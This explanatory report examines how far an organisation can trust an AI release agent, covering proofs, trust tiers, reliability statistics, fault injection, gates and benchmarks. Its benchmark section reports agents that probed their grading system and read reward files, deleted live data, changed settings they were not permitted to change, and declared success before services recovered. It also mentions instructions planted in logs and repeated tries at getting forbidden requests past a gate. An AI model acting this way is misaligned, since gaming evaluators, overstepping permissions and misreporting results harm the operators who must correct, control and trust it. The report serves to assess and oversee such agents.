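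Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the main public funder of this work, started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The agency also moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for modelling and proof, because AI was advancing faster than expected. These changes are only weak evidence about whether the original idea would work, since the stated reasons are the pace of AI and the politics.

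### When proofs become cheap

Proofs about ordinary software used to take an enormous amount of work. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Updating the proofs after adding one feature took about a person-year. Language models have changed this, and Donaldson dates the big improvement to late 2025. A model can write a long proof in Lean, and nobody has to trust the model, because a small conventional program checks every step. A wrong proof wastes computing time, but only a faulty checker would accept it.

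This strengthens the case for a check around the agent. The shop could aim to prove properties of the gate's actual code instead of a simplified model of it, and have a language model repair the proofs whenever the platform team changes the gate. Donaldson's own project aims to verify the software that runs language models by showing that fast implementations compute exactly the function that the model's mathematics defines. Success would address the mismatch that *Sable* describes, but the model could still make bad judgements even if the software computed them correctly.

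Donaldson doubts that AI will fundamentally change what automatic verification can handle, since a clever model can't reduce the number of states a system has. A proof checker also can't detect that a statement specifies the wrong thing. If a model formalises R1 without requiring the scan to be of the same build, Lean will still accept a correct proof of the faulty statement.

It isn't clear how often language models make such mistakes. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes the quality of the specifications they write as largely unexamined. When a proof attempt fails, it can be hard to tell whether the specification was wrong or the model just couldn't find the proof. Donaldson recommends reviewing specifications carefully and testing them, including with random inputs. For R1, a test in which one build passes the scan and a different build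 is promoted would expose the error.

Ammann expects that as proofs become more common, people will have to place more of their trust in the specifications, and wants better tools for examining those specifications. Such tools would help with R1 to R5, which engineers can state precisely and then correct. The shop still has no statement to prove for R6, so it has to find out how well the agent judges risky releases by comparing the agent's decisions with what happened.

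## What a track record can show

Organisations usually decide how far to trust a new engineer by looking at the engineer's past work, and Baqar and colleagues propose the same for delivery agents. Their agents move up through four trust tiers, and each move depends on a record of earlier decisions:

| Tier | What the agent may do | Record needed to enter |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Recommend only | None |
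| T1 | Act once a person has approved the action | 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations |
| T2 | Act alone within narrow limits, such as rolling back a canary with up to 20% of traffic | 90% agreement with the approvers over 50 actions |
| T3 | Promote builds and tune feature flags alone, with a kill switch and continuous audit | 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments |

### How little a hundred clean deployments rule out

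Write *p* for the chance that a deployment breaks the policy. Assume that this chance never changes and that deployments don't influence one another. An agent then completes 100 deployments without a violation with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

The record for T3 is therefore compatible with one violation in every 33 deployments. An agent that breaks the policy once in 100 deployments has a 37% chance of passing on the first attempt (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the count restarts after each violation, even an agent with a 3% violation rate will eventually complete 100 clean deployments in a row, after 667 deployments on average.

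To enter T1, an agent has to get 26 of 30 recommendations right, or 86.7%. A true accuracy *q* is compatible with that result if the two differ by no more than about two standard errors:

|0.867 − *q*| ≤ 1.96 · √(*q*(1 − *q*)/30)

Solving for *q* gives a range from 70% to 95%. An agent whose true accuracy is 80%, below the threshold, passes about one time in four.

The T2 criterion measures agreement with the approvers, so it depends on how carefully they read. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous one. An agent that proposed only such commands would have come close to the 90% threshold.

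The T3 criterion has a similar weakness. A correct gate prevents executed violations whatever the agent proposes, so a clean record may be due to the gate rather than the agent. To assess the agent, the shop would also have to count the requests the gate refused. Many deployments also give the agent no chance to break a rule. If one build in 50 has a critical vulnerability, 100 deployments include about two such builds, and two correct decisions leave an upper bound of 78% on how often the agent gets R1 wrong. An agent at T2 may also have earned its record mostly by rolling canaries back, which is weak evidence of how well it promotes them.

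Suppose the shop wants to show that violations occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 deployments. The number of clean deployments it needs is

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

Reaching 30,000 decisions without a violation takes about 26 years at 3.2 deployments a day, the rate in the case study by Baqar and colleagues. A single violation raises the required number to about 47,000. The ThousandEyes platform, with 9,000 promotions a month, would reach 30,000 in under four months, but only if promotions of all its services count as the same kind of decision.

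### Eight weeks with one service

Baqar and colleagues tried the first three tiers on a service that delivers a live dashboard to users' browsers. The agents spent two weeks at T0, two at T1 and four at T2. None reached T3, so the study has no evidence about agents that promote builds without approval.

The paper describes its results as "production-like but anonymized/simulated", which leaves it unclear whether anyone measured them. The table of results also disagrees with the text on every measure:

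| Measure | Table | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Time from commit to production | 4.8 to 3.6 hours | 5.2 to 3.4 hours |
| Deployments per day | 2.5 to 3.2 | 3.1 to 4.8 |
| Share of changes that fail | 8.5% to 5.9% | 9.8% to 6.1% |
| Time to recover from a failure | 65 to 48 minutes | 72 to 41 minutes |
| Agent decisions that people overrode | 12.6% | 14.3% |
| Agent decisions that experts judged correct | 85.2% | 87.5% |
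| Policy violations blocked | 1 | None |

The paper's conclusion repeats the more favourable figures from the text. Neither version gives the number of decisions used to calculate the accuracy, so readers cannot calculate its uncertainty. The absence of blocked violations, which the text presents as a sign of robust guardrails, could also mean that the gate never received a forbidden request. The study shows how an organisation might run such a trial, but it gives no support for the particular thresholds in the tiers.

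### Testing for very rare failures

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants met this problem decades ago. For civil aircraft, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer can conclude from *t*₀ hours without a failure. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of a further *t* hours without one is

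*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for some period without failure has an even chance of running for the same period again without failure. After 100 clean deployments, for example, the odds are even that the next 100 will also be clean. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer must first see a billion hours without failure.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion by calculating test times. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, recognises how hard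 it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

Finding and fixing bugs during the test doesn't remove the difficulty, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time at the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and at the 130th it was 70 times the estimate at that point.

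The shop's target of 1 in 10,000 is far more modest, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can establish modest levels of reliability. The shop's main obstacle is that it makes so few decisions.

An assessor who already has good reasons to trust a system needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends heavily on those reasons. *Conservative Bayesian inference* makes the dependence visible. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method considers every starting opinion compatible with them and reports the most pessimistic result. Suppose the shop's engineers are 80% sure that the violation rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and then see 1,000 clean deployments. How sure can they be that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000? In the worst case, the rate is either exactly 1 in 10,000 or just above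 1 in 1,000, so their confidence is

0.8 · 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ / (0.8 · 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.2 · 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 91%

Most of that 91% was there before the first deployment. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives similar worst-case figures for the chance that software will keep running without failure.

### When the count has to start again

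All the bounds so far assume that each deployment is an independent test, but real deployments repeat the same kinds of change. Suppose the shop's 100 deployments consist of ten kinds of change, each made ten times, and the agent always treats the same kind in the same way. The shop then has only ten independent observations, and its upper bound rises from 3% to 26%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) proposes using a broader statistical model that allows for dependence and again taking the pessimistic result. The resulting claim no longer relies on assuming independence, but it is usually weaker.

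The bounds also assume stable conditions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. A record from quiet spring months is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in the weeks before Christmas, and even weaker evidence of how it will respond to an attacker who plants instructions in a log.

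Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, go further and doubt that the classical definition of reliability fits agents at all. That definition requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, and they argue that agents have none of these. The shop does have a precise definition of failure for R1 to R3, but it still can't list everything the agent will have to deal with.

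The assumption that the model stays the same may be the one that fails most often. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the equivalent case of a bug fix, which can make a program worse by any amount if it is bad. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards. If a vendor replaces the shop's model every two months, each version handles about 195 deployments. Even if all of them are clean, the bound for that version never falls below 1.5%, however many years the shop continues.

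The vendor's history of good updates gives the shop some evidence about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all of its *n* previous uses, and we started with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five good updates, that is 6/7, or about 86%. But the formula treats all updates as alike, and a new generation of models may differ greatly from the last. A change to the agent's instructions or tools raises the same problem, and the shop may make such changes every week.

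### Replay, injected faults and conformal thresholds

Butler and Finelli made one exception to their pessimistic conclusion, for systems that make decisions rarely but that testers can run quickly. A delivery agent qualifies because the shop needs only a few decisions a day but can give the agent the records of an old release and get an answer within minutes. At five minutes per case, 100 copies of the agent could work through 30,000 cases in about 25 hours.

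Someone or something still has to check whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli warn. A program can do this for R1 to R3. For R6, an engineer spending ten minutes on each case would need 5,000 hours.

The shop also doesn't have 30,000 old releases. Baqar and colleagues recommend replaying at least 100 past incidents. Replaying 100 incidents 300 times each would produce 30,000 runs and show whether the agent is consistent, but it wouldn't test the agent in any new situations. Replay also can't show whether a canary release that engineers rolled back would have recovered.

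Replay is more useful when the model changes, because the shop can run the old and new versions on the same cases:

P(new version breaks the policy) ≤ P(old version breaks it) + P(the two versions decide differently)

If the versions agree on 1,000 representative cases, the last term is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, and the shop can keep most of what it learned about the old version. If they often disagree, engineers can concentrate on the cases where they do.

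*Fault injection* means causing failures on purpose, such as slow responses or a broken release, to see how the agent reacts. Baqar and colleagues suggest injecting failures at rates of up to 15%. The main benefit is that testers don't have to wait for rare events. Suppose 2% of the shop's canaries are faulty. If the agent promotes none of 300 deliberately broken ones, we can be 95% confident that it promotes fewer than 1% of broken canaries. It would then promote a broken canary in at most 0.02 × 0.01 of all releases, or 1 in 5,000. Showing the same with ordinary deployments would take 15,000 of them without such a mistake. The calculation assumes that the injected faults resemble real ones and that the 2% is correct, and it leaves out faults that nobody thought to inject.

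*Conformal methods* turn an unreliable score into a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a model gives every release a risk score, and engineers have identified 199 past releases that really were risky. The shop sets its threshold at the tenth-lowest score among those 199, and an engineer must approve any release that scores at or above it. When the next risky release arrives, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest ten, so the chance of missing it is at most

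10 / 200 = 5%

This holds even if the model's scores are poor, though a poor model will also send many harmless releases to the engineers. But the new release must be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that it could just as well have come at any point among them. A new model, a different season or an attacker who adapts to the threshold can break that condition. The 5% is also an average, so the method might miss every risky schema change and still stay within 5% overall. To bring the miss rate down to 1 in 10,000, the shop would need at least 9,999 examples of risky releases.

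### How reliable current operations agents are

Published benchmarks can't replace the shop's own record, but they do show how often current agents fail at similar work. In October 2026, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, reported 3,000 attempts by ten combinations of model and software to repair live applications. The benchmark has 20 tasks, and the agent gets one hour for each. Programs then make two checks:

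- **Outcome:** whether response times and error rates stay within limits for three minutes of continued traffic.
- **Safety:** whether the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the fault, the agent changed only what the task allowed, and protected data are intact.

The best configuration passed both checks in 64.3% of attempts. With three attempts per task at each setting, that figure is based on 60 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 75%.

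Many agents found the right repair and still failed. They carried out every step of the reference solution in 55% of attempts but passed only 59% of those. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered. In nearly all the rest, it failed a safety check, for example by raising a connection limit too far after setting it correctly. For eight of the models, moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, while the cost per attempt more than doubled.

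In 448 Incident-Arena attempts, or 15% of the total, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. This is Incident-Arena's closest measure of compliance, but it doesn't show how often agents break a policy they have read, because the limits apply only to a single task and the checks were hidden from the agents. UnderSpecBench likewise tests boundaries that the prompt may not state.

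Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, had published a smaller benchmark in August. They gave 18 configurations three attempts at each of 12 tasks, from restoring power to a server to repairing a database, with full administrator rights. Most of the tasks award partial credit. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code had the highest average score, 89.2%, but it completed only 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly (77.8%). Gao and colleagues also sorted the individual checks by purpose:

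| What the check covers | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| The system works again | 91.5% |
| The repair lasts | 80.9% |
| The agent cleaned up afterwards | 38.9% |

The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it may not hold elsewhere. But it suggests that organisations will overestimate their agents if they count a decision as good once the service recovers.

InfraBench has no policy for the agents to follow. A language model reviewed their 16,511 commands for danger, and the published findings include 27 of them. Gao and colleagues warn against reading this as a risk rate, because the logs and the review were incomplete. Twenty-two of the 27 were attempts to inspect the grading system, and one configuration ran the grading script and read the reward files. A track record is weaker evidence if the agent can find out how its evaluators score it. In the two most destructive cases, agents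 that were supposed to be repairing a database deleted live data from it.

Rabanser and colleagues measured compliance more directly, though in customer service and general office tasks instead of operations. Their study first appeared in February 2026, and the revised version covers 15 models. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and reliability as a whole improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The newest models stated their overall confidence more accurately, but on the office tasks they were no better than earlier models at telling which of their own answers were wrong. A release agent would need that ability to know when to ask an engineer.

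For the airline tasks, GPT-4o judged whether each conversation broke rules such as verifying the customer's identity. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. This measures compliance with written rules, but GPT-4o is an older model and makes mistakes as a judge. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide a rare but catastrophic action.

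The three studies therefore leave a gap, because two test operations agents but mainly measure whether the repair worked, while the third measures compliance in a different kind of job. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of research up to August 2026. The evidence is fairly strong for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much weaker for agents that change configurations or act without supervision, which are at T2 and T3 in Baqar and colleagues' scheme.

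### What a gate takes off the model

The figure of 26 years assumes that every violation the agent proposes reaches production. With a gate in place, a violation takes effect only if the agent proposes it and the gate misses it. If *p* is now the share of decisions in which the agent proposes a violation, and *m* is the share of those that the gate misses, then

rate of executed violations = *p* · *m*

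For a target of 1 in 10,000, the record that the agent needs depends on the gate:

| Violations the gate misses | Proposed violations the shop can tolerate | Clean proposals needed | Time at 3.2 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no gate) | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 26 years |
| 86% (the human testers in Anthropic's study) | 1 in 8,600 | 25,800 | 22 years |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.6 years |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 months |

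A gate that misses 1% of violations lowers the requirement on the model by a factor of 100. The shop can also measure the gate much faster than it can measure the agent, because it can write and submit forbidden requests itself. If the gate refuses all of 300 representative requests, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound and the bound on the agent then hold together with at least 90% confidence.

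The calculation works only if *m* is the miss rate for the violations that this agent proposes, and those may be the hardest to catch. A gate can miss the same problems as the agent, just as a judge model can. Littlewood and Strigini describe how even programs written by separate teams for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If a developer copies a vulnerable library into the code without declaring it, the agent and the scanner may both overlook it, and the gate's miss rate for such builds is then 100%. Repeated attempts also weaken the gate. An agent that tries ten different versions of a forbidden request, each with a 1% chance of getting through, succeeds about 10% of the time.

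The shop has no rule for R6 to put in the gate, so the agent's own record is the only evidence for the claim. If one release in ten falls at a busy time, the agent makes about 117 such judgements a year. A year without a mistake would show that it gets fewer than about 2.5% of them wrong, provided that the vendor doesn't change the model during the year and that engineers can recognise a mistake.
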